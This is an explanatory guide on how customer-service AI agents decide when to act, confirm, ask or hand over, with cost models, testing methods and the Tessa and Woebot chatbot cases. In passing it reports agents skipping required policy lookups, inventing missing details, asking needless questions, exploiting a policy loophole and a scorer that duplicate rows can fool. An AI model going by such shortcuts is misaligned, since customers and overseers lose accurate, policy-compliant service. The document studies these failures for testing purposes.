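Asking before every step would be slow, and customers would soon stop reading the questions. Whether the agent asks should depend on how likely it is to have misread the request, how much harm the wrong action would do, whether the company can undo it, and how much of a burden another turn would be.

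### Comparing the expected costs

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in the middle range, and went ahead if it was high. The cut-off points depend on how good or bad each outcome is for the user, so a design that makes wrong guesses less harmful lets the program act on weaker evidence.

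The same comparison applies to the airline. Let p be the probability that the reading is right, and W the loss from acting on a wrong one.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)W |
| Read back and carry on | r + (1 − p)aW |
| Ask and wait | q + (1 − p)bW |
| Hand over | h |

Here r and q are the costs of the extra words and the extra turn, a and b are the shares of misreadings that the customer fails to correct, and h is the cost of staff time. The formulas assume that staff always get the request right and that a misreading adds no further cost once the customer corrects it.

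Suppose a customer writes, "Please take me off Friday's flight", and 95% of customers who write this want to cancel. A wrong cancellation costs the customer $300 for a new ticket. Reading the cancellation back to the customer costs 10 cents and misses 80% of errors, asking a question costs 50 cents and misses 20%, and handing over to a staff member costs $6. The last column shows the same case at an airline that restores cancelled bookings for free, where a mistake costs only about $2 in time.

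| Option | Wrong action costs $300 | Wrong action costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $15.00 | $0.10 |
| Read back and carry on | $12.10 | $0.18 |
| Ask and wait | $3.50 | $0.52 |
| Hand over | $6.00 | $6.00 |

With $300 at stake, the agent should ask if its reading is between about 91% and 99.8% likely to be right. Above that range, acting unchecked is cheapest, and below it, handing over to a person is. If the airline can restore the booking, the agent should act whenever the reading is at least 75% likely to be right. The amounts are invented, but the example shows why a single confidence threshold for all actions makes little sense. A company could also fool itself when setting these thresholds, because the customer loses the $300 while the company pays the $6.

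The 80% for reading back is close to a measured figure. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) derived similar formulas from recordings of 16 people using a spoken navigation system, measuring effort in syllables. When the system read back something it had misheard, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. When it asked about something it had heard correctly, they failed to confirm it 33% of the time. The system used fragments such as "Red?", which many users didn't recognise as a check, so full sentences probably do better.

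A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in an agent called REVOIR. A language model lists what the user might mean and simulates the answers to a possible question. REVOIR then estimates how much better its action would be with an answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct it afterwards. All the users were simulated, and real users may be less patient.

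The principle also helps decide when to ask. The airline's cancellation and rebooking flows both need the reservation id, so the agent can get that first. The records may then show that only one of the two is possible, before the agent has to ask whether the customer wants to cancel or move the booking.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between asking, searching, a reversible action and an irreversible one. For training, they copied test conversations at 1,036 points, tried each available kind of action, and recorded task success, interaction cost and whether the agent made an unauthorised irreversible change. The gains were modest, at most 0.0575 on the benchmark's overall score, and the agents were small. The benefit was also closely related to how often the small model overruled the agent. The most dependable version stopped intervening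 once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row.

### Estimating the chance of a misreading

The simplest way to get p is to prompt the model for its confidence, but the results are poor. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities that the model assigns to the words it generates are a much better guide. *MICE for CATs* (2025) trains a separate estimator on the model's internal signals, which requires access to those signals.

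Agents that work over many steps have the same problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late, so developers should check long conversations separately from short ones. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so.

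A developer can turn any score into a usable p by labelling a sample of real messages and counting how often the model was right at each score. This works for mistakes that cost little. For the $300 cancellation, the developer would need to show an error rate below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 labelled messages with no errors. Confirming every such action is simpler, and the airline's policy already requires it.

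The reading is also doubtful when more than one flow fits the message. The interpretation layer can list every flow that the message could plausibly start, and code can require a question if two flows on the list have different consequences. Asking then doesn't depend on the model's choice, as it does with CALM's `Clarify` command.

A developer can also have the same message translated several times and compare the results. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service does this when testing a chatbot's answers against a policy written in formal logic. According to Amazon's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate the text independently, and the confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If the score is below a threshold set by the developer, the service returns `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`, along with up to two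 competing interpretations and scenarios that show how they differ.

Suppose an employee asks, "I've been working here for 2 years. Am I eligible for parental leave?" and the rule requires more than 12 months. If one model sets the number of months to 24 and another sets it to 2, the rule gives opposite verdicts. AWS recommends describing the variable better or asking the user to clarify. Raising the threshold for agreement between the models lets fewer wrong translations through but flags more messages as ambiguous. A `VALID` result covers only what the models translated. In AWS's example, an answer about late homework might pass even if the doctor's note is fake, because the policy has no variable for that.

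Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who built the service, report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that it exceeds 99% soundness on their benchmarks, meaning it almost never declares an invalid statement valid. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a test of a related method on Texas statutes. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. Rules whose two logical versions disagreed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as the others, so disagreement is a useful warning.

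Agreement between translations is weaker evidence than disagreement. Every model may interpret "I can't make Friday's flight" in its most common sense, and the score will be 1.0 even for customers who meant something else. Comparing translations detects messages that are hard for models, which are not always the ones that customers use to mean different things. An agent's translations are easy to compare, because code can check whether commands such as `StartFlow(cancel_booking)` and `StartFlow(change_booking)` differ, but each extra translation requires another model call.

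Finally, a reading can conflict with the records. Something is probably wrong if the agent reads a message as being about a Friday flight and the customer has none, or if the bank's recogniser returned "Robin" and the customer has only ever paid a Robert. Code can run such checks on every message with very little computation, but they miss any misreading that fits the records.

### Models that decide for themselves when to ask

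Most models ask too few clarifying questions when left to decide for themselves. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models tended to answer too early, and that they got worse as the conversation went on. *AgentAbstain* cites earlier work in which agents invented missing details for tool calls instead of asking for them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning, apparently because they spent it polishing the answer.

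Some models have the opposite fault. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. A company that changes models may therefore find its agent asking customers too many questions or too few.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that if agents received the information they asked for, success would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8 when the context was unclear. But when the instructions lacked a constraint, a gap of 33.6 points hardly changed, probably because the agent can't tell from the request that a limit is missing. If a customer will pay at most $500 but doesn't say so, the agent is unlikely to ask about price, so the flow should always ask for such limits or show the price before it acts.

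### A confirmation that can expose the mistake

A confirmation helps only if it lets the customer notice when the agent has misunderstood them, so it should name the action, the object and the consequence.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Vague | "Shall I go ahead and sort out Friday's flight for you?" |
| Specific | "Cancel your booking from Boston to Chicago on Friday 11 December? You will lose your seat and need a new ticket to travel on another day." |

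The customer who wants to fly on Saturday would happily say yes to the first version and almost certainly object to the second.

Code should build the specific confirmation question from the command that is about to run. It takes the reservation id from the pending tool call, looks up the route and date, and puts them into an approved template. If a model writes the question from the conversation instead, it may correctly ask about moving the trip to Saturday while the pending call cancels it. A customer who answers "yes" would then approve an action they were never asked about. A chat window can also offer buttons labelled "Cancel the booking", "Change the date" and "Keep the booking". The system then doesn't have to interpret a "yes", and a customer whose request was misread as a cancellation can choose to change the date.

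In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of an approval prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
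|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information clearly helped. Stating the consequence gave a further 7.9-point reduction after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers were judging office tasks, often with a violation spread over several steps. Customers know what they want, which should make a wrong action easier to spot, but they are less likely than the volunteers to spend half a minute on a prompt.

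Many people stop reading prompts after the first few. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), attackers may also try to wear users down with prompts.

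Each unnecessary question therefore makes the customer less likely to read the next one, an effect that q leaves out. The agent should ask for confirmation only of changes that matter, and make confirmations for irreversible changes look different, for instance by having the customer choose a labelled action instead of "yes".

### How many wrong actions remain

An illustrative count shows how the rules and the confirmation work together. Out of 100,000 requests, suppose the model misreads 2%, the rules permit 60% of the misread actions, and confirmation catches 80% of those:

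100,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 × (1 − 0.80) = 240 wrong actions.

The rules block 800 of the 2,000 misread requests, and the customers stop another 960. Many of the 800 are still failures, because those customers may have been refused something they never asked for.

The result depends heavily on how the confirmation is worded. At the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study, the prompt that stated the consequence would leave about 290 wrong actions, and the short description would leave 660. The 80% must also be measured on misread requests rather than on all confirmations, because a model that misread the request may also misread the reply.

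Asking customers to confirm also loses some good requests. If all 98,000 customers whose requests the model interpreted correctly have to confirm, and one in a hundred gives up or presses the wrong button, the company loses up to 980 good requests to prevent 960 bad actions. That loss is worth accepting when the bad actions would cancel flights, but not when they would only change seats.

### Correcting, undoing and handing over

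The remaining errors are discovered only if the customer notices them and the agent responds properly. Linguists call this repair. The review *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone began a repair about every 1.4 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which people did so less often when they knew the words came from a software agent. A lack of complaints during the conversation is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood.

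Corrections can be very short. In one example from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), a bank customer asks to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". In another, the assistant understands "Robin" and the customer says "No to Robert". Whoever made the mistake, the agent should change only the corrected value and ask for confirmation again. Agents often fail before this point because they struggle to recognise when a user is signalling trouble (*Mm, Wat?*, 2025).

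Models also differ in how they react to an objection. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems and then challenged each answer, for example with "Are you sure?" GPT-4o repeated more than 70% of its wrong answers to answerable problems. A DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers, but it also abandoned 31% to 43% of its right ones. Those models are now old, and the study tested maths problems rather than bookings, but neither behaviour is acceptable in an agent that handles money.

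Code can avoid both by separating the customer's choices from recorded facts, as PolicyGuide does. If a customer corrects a choice, for example by saying "No, I meant Saturday", the agent should always stop the pending action. If a customer disputes a recorded fact, such as the booking time, the agent should look it up again and, if the customer still disagrees, pass the case to someone who can investigate.

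The company also needs a way to reverse an action after the agent has started it, and the simplest is to delay the irreversible step. The agent could tell the customer that the booking will end in an hour, email the same notice with a "Keep my booking" button, and hold the seat until then. The delay helps only customers who notice the mistake in time. If half of the customers facing a wrong cancellation do, at a cost of $2 each, the average cost of a wrong cancellation falls from $300 to $151, which is still far too high to skip the confirmation. Some actions, such as blocking a stolen card, cannot be delayed, but the bank can usually unblock a card.

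Handing over makes sense when a question has failed once or twice, when the customer asks for a person, or when a mistake would be much worse than taking up staff time. The staff member should receive the whole conversation, the commands the model issued, the tool calls that ran or failed, and the unresolved question. A summary alone can pass on the agent's misreading. A staff member who reads "Customer wants to cancel" may take it as fact, but the customer's own sentence, "I can't make Friday's flight", shows that they might want to change the flight instead. The agent should also tell the customer whether anything has already changed.

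In mental-health support, a misreading is often easy to correct. Woebot Health describes how its chatbot named the problems it had detected, such as low mood and trouble in a relationship, and then asked, "Am I hearing you correctly?" A possible crisis requires much more caution. If a service considers a missed crisis 500 times as bad as an unnecessary handover, it should hand the conversation to a person whenever the chance of a crisis exceeds 1 in 500. A direct question about safety can help the person who takes over, but the handover shouldn't depend on the answer, since someone in danger may say that everything is fine.

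## Testing the agent before and after release

The estimate of 240 wrong actions per 100,000 requests assumed that the model misreads 2% of requests and that customers catch 80% of the wrong actions the rules let through. A company has to measure these rates on its own agent. It makes sense to test the smallest parts first, where faults are easy to find and trace, and to involve real customers last.

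| Test | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule on known facts | Wrong limits, wrong defaults, crashes when a fact is missing | Requirements that nobody coded; false facts from the model |
| Interpretation layer on varied messages | Wrong tasks, wrong values, false consent | Errors that build up over several turns; phrasings nobody thought of |
| Whole conversations with simulated users | Skipped questions, loops after a refusal, wrong final records | Problems that only real customers cause |
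| Supervised release | Unexpected requests, real phrasing, messy records | Rare failures; mistakes that the supervisor also overlooks |
| Review of live logs | Gradual changes, new kinds of request, some rare failures | Misreadings that fit the recorded words; harm that customers never report |

Tests of the fixed rules need no language model, so a developer can run all of them within seconds of an edit. Besides the pairs of cases on either side of each limit, the tests should cover missing facts, such as a booking with no recorded time, and a lost database connection. For each of these failures, someone has to decide in advance whether the agent should allow the action, block it or hand over to a person.

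### Building tests for the interpretation layer

An interpretation test gives the model a message and the conversation so far, then compares the model's commands with a list of acceptable ones. For the airline, the cases might include these:

| Kind of message | Example | Acceptable response | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Scrap my Friday trip, I'm staying home" | Start the cancellation flow | Start the rebooking flow |
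| Correction | "Actually, make it Sunday", after the agent asks to confirm Saturday | Set the date to Sunday | Set `confirmed` to true |
| Unsupported request | "Put my ticket in my sister's name", where no flow does this | Refuse or hand over | Start the cancellation flow |
| Ambiguous message | "I can't make Friday's flight" | Ask whether to cancel or move the trip | Start the cancellation flow |

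*ToolRobustBench* (2026) lists useful ways to vary a request. A tester can rephrase it indirectly, make a quantity vague, add a distracting second topic, or have the user revise a requirement late. Voice agents also need spoken versions of these tests. *Voice Agents* mentions testing whether an agent drops its first interpretation when the speaker changes their mind mid-sentence.

The labels should come from people who know the company's tasks. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. If they disagree about what a customer wants, the acceptable response is probably a clarifying question. Anthropic also recommends testing both cases where the agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. If the test set contained only ambiguous requests, an agent that always asks for clarification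 would get full marks.

Overall accuracy can hide a rare but serious mistake. Suppose a company tests two versions of its agent on 1,000 messages, 40 of them from customers who want to move a flight. Version A makes 30 mistakes, all of them needless questions. Version B makes 20: ten needless questions and ten cancellations of flights that customers wanted to move, a quarter of all such requests. B is more accurate, 98% to 97%, but at the earlier costs of 50 cents for a question and $300 for a wrong cancellation, its mistakes cost $3,005 and A's cost $15.

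If five in 1,000 messages to a mental-health service disclose a risk of suicide, a model that misses all five can still be 99.5% accurate. The service should collect a separate, much larger set of such messages and report the share the model misses. To estimate the model's performance across the whole service, it can weight the results by how common each kind of message is.

### How much a clean result proves

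Suppose an agent gets through 300 independent test conversations without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If an agent handles 300 test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That would be 100 failures a day for a company with 10,000 daily conversations. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. When there are no failures in n conversations, the limit is approximately 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

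The same calculation applies separately to each serious kind of message. If the test set contains 30 messages that disclose a risk and the model catches them all, it might still miss nearly 10% of such messages in general.

The conversations must also be independent and resemble the ones the agent will have. Ten paraphrases each of 30 requests are not 300 independent tests, because a model that misunderstands one paraphrase will probably misunderstand several others of the same request. Running 50 tasks six times each likewise measures how consistent the agent is on those tasks, as pass^k does, but provides little evidence about how it will perform on other tasks.

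### Simulated customers and real ones

Companies can run thousands of test conversations because a language model plays the customer. These tests can reveal errors, such as the agent asking for the same ID twice or saying it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

The test environment can have faults too. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the simulated customer database returned an empty list when it didn't recognise a query, so the agent concluded there was nothing to do. The order of the records also hid the customers the agent was not supposed to contact. The researchers discarded 51 pilot runs because of these and similar faults. Scoring programs can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must leave a correct password record for each of five people. The program only checks for five correct rows, so five copies of one person's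 record pass.

Even when the environment works, simulated customers differ from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people but scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

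The simulated customers were easier to serve than the human ones. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of human messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Many simulators gave all their details at the start and rarely complained. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on these findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

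But an agent sometimes does better with real customers than with simulated ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the tasks it had never completed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of human participants in the United States, and on those it had completed in three of five runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. The gap on the first group is probably partly chance, since the agent may have failed five times in a row through bad luck and there were only three tasks per level. Still, success with simulated customers was a poor guide to which tasks people would have trouble with.

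The average also hid a gap between dialect groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. A company that tests only with a simulator would be unlikely to notice this gap.

A change in the simulator can also be mistaken for a change in the agent. In a separate test by Seshadri and colleagues on all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Comparisons between two versions of an agent therefore need the same simulator, and preferably a second one as a check.

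Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with user simulators and a smaller set with people, with the smaller set covering each domain and both easy and hard tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares new simulators with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study.

Human judgements need checking as well. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. Some of these were probably good outcomes that the program didn't recognise. But a customer can't see the database, and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids or that was never issued.

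### When a benchmark is nearly solved

A public benchmark can help a company choose a model only while models still score differently on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On the 114-task telecom part of τ²-bench, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% and a third-place score of 98.9%, a difference of less than half a task.

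The few remaining failures may come from mistakes in the benchmark. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy and was marked as failing, although its solution was better for the customer. An airline might not consider the solution better, but it would want to know about the loophole.

When models score near the maximum on a test, a harder test can replace it for a while. In March 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the best model completed about 25% of new banking tasks when it had to search 698 documents, and about 40% when it was given the right documents. Newer models will have improved on these scores.

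An easy test can still reveal when something breaks. Anthropic suggests keeping a set of difficult tasks to show what a new version can do and a regression set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass. Difficult tasks move to the regression set once the agent has mastered them. An agent that scores 99% on the regression set may still not be ready for release, because the set contains only problems that someone has already thought of.

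### Near misses: the right result without the check

A customer writes, "I booked this morning, please cancel," and the agent cancels without looking up the booking time. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the agent gets full marks, but the same behaviour would break the policy if the customer were lying.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such cases. The method goes through a finished conversation and stops at each tool call that changes data. It then replays the code that ToolGuard generated for that tool, identifies which records the code needs to read, and searches the earlier part of the conversation for any lookup that gave the agent the same information. If there is none and the final result is still correct, the conversation is a near miss.

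The study tested six models on a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, with four runs per task. Near misses occurred in 4% to 8.5% of all runs, and in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent called a tool that changes data. The rate among successful conversations is higher, because these totals include failed ones. The agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight was available. Some also relied on the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

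GPT-5-chat had the fewest detected policy violations but the most near misses. An agent can therefore look compliant partly because the test customers happen to tell the truth. One remedy is to run each task twice, once with a truthful customer and once with a customer whose claim contradicts the records.

The measured rate of near misses depends heavily on the code that searches the conversations. One of the researchers read about 400 conversations and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched this result exactly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17% for one agent and 20% for the other, mostly because it failed to detect lookups that the agents had made.

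Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Kang and colleagues counted individual changes instead of conversations and found that 33.8% of GPT-5.4's changes lacked a required lookup without the PolicyGuard verifier and 29.1% with it. *PolicyGuide* counts only changes in successful conversations and reports that PolicyGuard raised the rate from 25.4% to 32.5%. A near-miss rate is most useful for comparing versions of one agent that are checked by the same code.

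Some skipped steps should not count as failures. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that in 128 of 140 conversations, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's policy forbids but its scoring does not penalize. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. A reasonable compromise is to require a step only if skipping it could harm someone in a case with different facts, and to accept any lookup that returns the same information.

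### Why most blocks can be wrong

A check that looks accurate in testing can still be wrong most of the time when it blocks something. Suppose it catches 95% of violations and wrongly stops 2% of permitted actions, and 1% of the agent's actions are violations. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 1,000 are violations, and the check blocks 950 of them;
- 99,000 are permitted, and the check blocks 1,980 of them.

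The check is therefore right in 950 of 2,930 blocks, or about 32%. The result changes dramatically with the share of violations:

| Share of actions that are violations | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The first row resembles a test set in which half of the cases are violations. A company that measures the check only on such a set will greatly overestimate how often the check is right when it blocks something in live use. The table also shows why a gate needs retesting when a better model attempts fewer violations.

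If 32% of a check's blocks are correct, it blocks about two permitted actions for each violation it stops. The check is still worth having if a violation does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong block.

Staff alerts about suspicious conversations have the same problem. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. If only one alert in 20 is real, staff will soon dismiss them.

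### Supervised release and live logs

At the start of a supervised release, the agent can propose actions while an employee handles the conversation. The employee should choose an action before seeing the agent's proposal, because people easily approve plausible suggestions. Each disagreement then points to a misreading by the agent, an unclear policy or a mistake by the employee. Once disagreements are rare, the agent can act alone for a small share of customers, starting with actions that the company can undo.

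This stage exposes the agent to real phrasing and real records, but it is too small to find rare failures. Supervisors can also make an agent look safer than it is by correcting its mistakes, so the company should count every intervention as a failure of the agent.

After full release, the logs contain far more conversations than anyone can read. Estimating how often problems occur requires a random sample, but such a sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a missed disclosure of risk, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

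Reviewers therefore need targeted samples as well. An airline can look for customers who rebook the same route soon after a cancellation, which might mean they wanted to change their flight rather than cancel it. A mental-health service can run a deliberately oversensitive screen on conversations that did not trigger a handover, and have clinicians read those it flags. The clinicians should also read some that the screen did not flag, to find out what it misses.

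Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week and turning failures that users report into test cases. Complaints alone are a poor sample because few users report problems, and those who do tend to report severe ones.

### What to retest after a change

A new model can improve on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such a case a negative flip. Its rate is

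number of cases right before and wrong now / number of cases right before.

If the old model handled 900 of 1,000 messages correctly and the new one handles 930, the new one may have fixed 60 and broken 30. It would then fail on 3.3% (30/900) of the messages the old model handled correctly, and all 30 could be date changes that it now treats as cancellations. Because outputs vary, some results would flip between correct and incorrect even without an update, so the developer should also run the old model twice and count the flips between those runs.

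Related tests measure whether harmless changes to a message affect the decision. In *Alteron* (2026), a new version of a classifier raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of cases in which the decision stayed the same after testers inserted extra spaces into the text fell from 69% to 45%.

Which tests to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model | All interpretation tests, verifier tests, checks on rephrased replies, and whole conversations; confidence thresholds need new measurements |
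| Prompt | The same tests, because one sentence can affect unrelated tasks |
| Rule | Its own cases, tests for conflicts with other rules, a replay over old conversations, and conversations in which it blocks something |
| Flow | Every path through it, corrections and interruptions, and interpretation tests for all similar flows |

Adding a flow usually changes the prompt too, because the model chooses from a list that includes the flow's description. If the airline adds a flow for changing names, the model may send some customers there who want to change a date. Name-change requests that the test set labels as unsupported also need new labels.

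The agent also needs testing when the company's records or tools change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting any component that changes, along with its connections to the other components. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression set that includes past failures and runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change.

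Companies often rewrite their prompts when they adopt a new model. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing the new model with the old prompts first, so that a failure has only one possible cause. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company whose first move to a new model took a couple of months. Later moves took a couple of weeks, once the company had a set procedure and test suite.

A single line in a prompt can do damage that a narrow test set doesn't detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's messages. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests before Anthropic released it on April 16, 2026. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after release. Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every prompt change and releases riskier changes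 gradually.

In the same period, a bug made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, but only when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took over a week. Customers also leave a chat and come back later, so a regression set should include conversations with long pauses.

Sometimes the provider changes something without telling the company. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a hidden change, though a single failure could also be ordinary variation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and regularly running a few test cases whose results would reveal a change. For the airline, "I can't make Friday's flight" would be a good daily test.

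## What deployed services have shown

A supplier's undisclosed change can cause worse problems than a failed test. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had a chatbot called Tessa, which a company named Cass ran for free. In the spring of 2023, Tessa began giving dieting advice. NEDA says it did not know that the chatbot could write its own answers.

### Tessa: a new feature under an old name

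Psychologists built the chatbot Tessa with NEDA funding to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version they tested could send only replies that people had written in advance. They chose this design because they didn't think AI was ready for these users. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, says that by design "it couldn't go off the rails".

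In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that uses a generative model to compose new replies, but the chatbot was still called Tessa.

In May 2023, while NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa, the chatbot was tried by Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. She asked how Tessa supports people with eating disorders, and the answer included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell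 sent it her screenshots.

Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michigan Public quotes both but not the contract. Both could be telling the truth if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody told NEDA what this one did.

They also disagree about the earlier warnings. In October 2022, NEDA forwarded screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another eating-disorder charity to snack on fruit instead of chips. Rauws says this text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines. Thompson says she doesn't know which event he means. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen a generated answer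 months before Maxwell did, though it may not have known that the answer was generated.

The original argument for Tessa's safety was that experts could read every reply it could send. That stopped being true when a model began to write some of the replies. A study of the first version may still be good evidence that its prewritten exercises help people, provided that Cass did not change them, but it is not evidence about the new answers. On May 31, the day after the suspension, Morris was still reporting that Tessa had a limited set of programmed responses, which was true only of the earlier design.

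NEDA could have rerun its tests after the upgrade only if it had known there was a change to test. An organisation in its position needs the supplier to list which replies are prewritten and which a model may generate, and it needs a contract that forbids changes to that list without written consent.

A general content filter would probably have passed the dieting advice, since most of it would look unremarkable on a fitness website. It was harmful because of who was asking. NEDA's policy ruled out such advice, but a policy has no effect on a chatbot until someone turns it into a check. If the snack advice was prewritten, the older design's closed list of replies also failed to keep harmful advice from users, because no suitable reviewer had read the list closely enough.

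Nobody has published how many people talked to the upgraded Tessa or how many of them received advice like this, so the case is good evidence that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

### Woebot: a model that sorts and people who write

Woebot was a chatbot for low mood and anxiety that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to notice and question their negative thoughts. Its maker wanted the flexibility of language models but did not let them write its replies. Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023) explain in *AI at Woebot Health* that Woebot most commonly used a language model to sort a user's message into one of a fixed set of categories. Software then directed the user to text that the company's writers had prepared with clinicians for that category.

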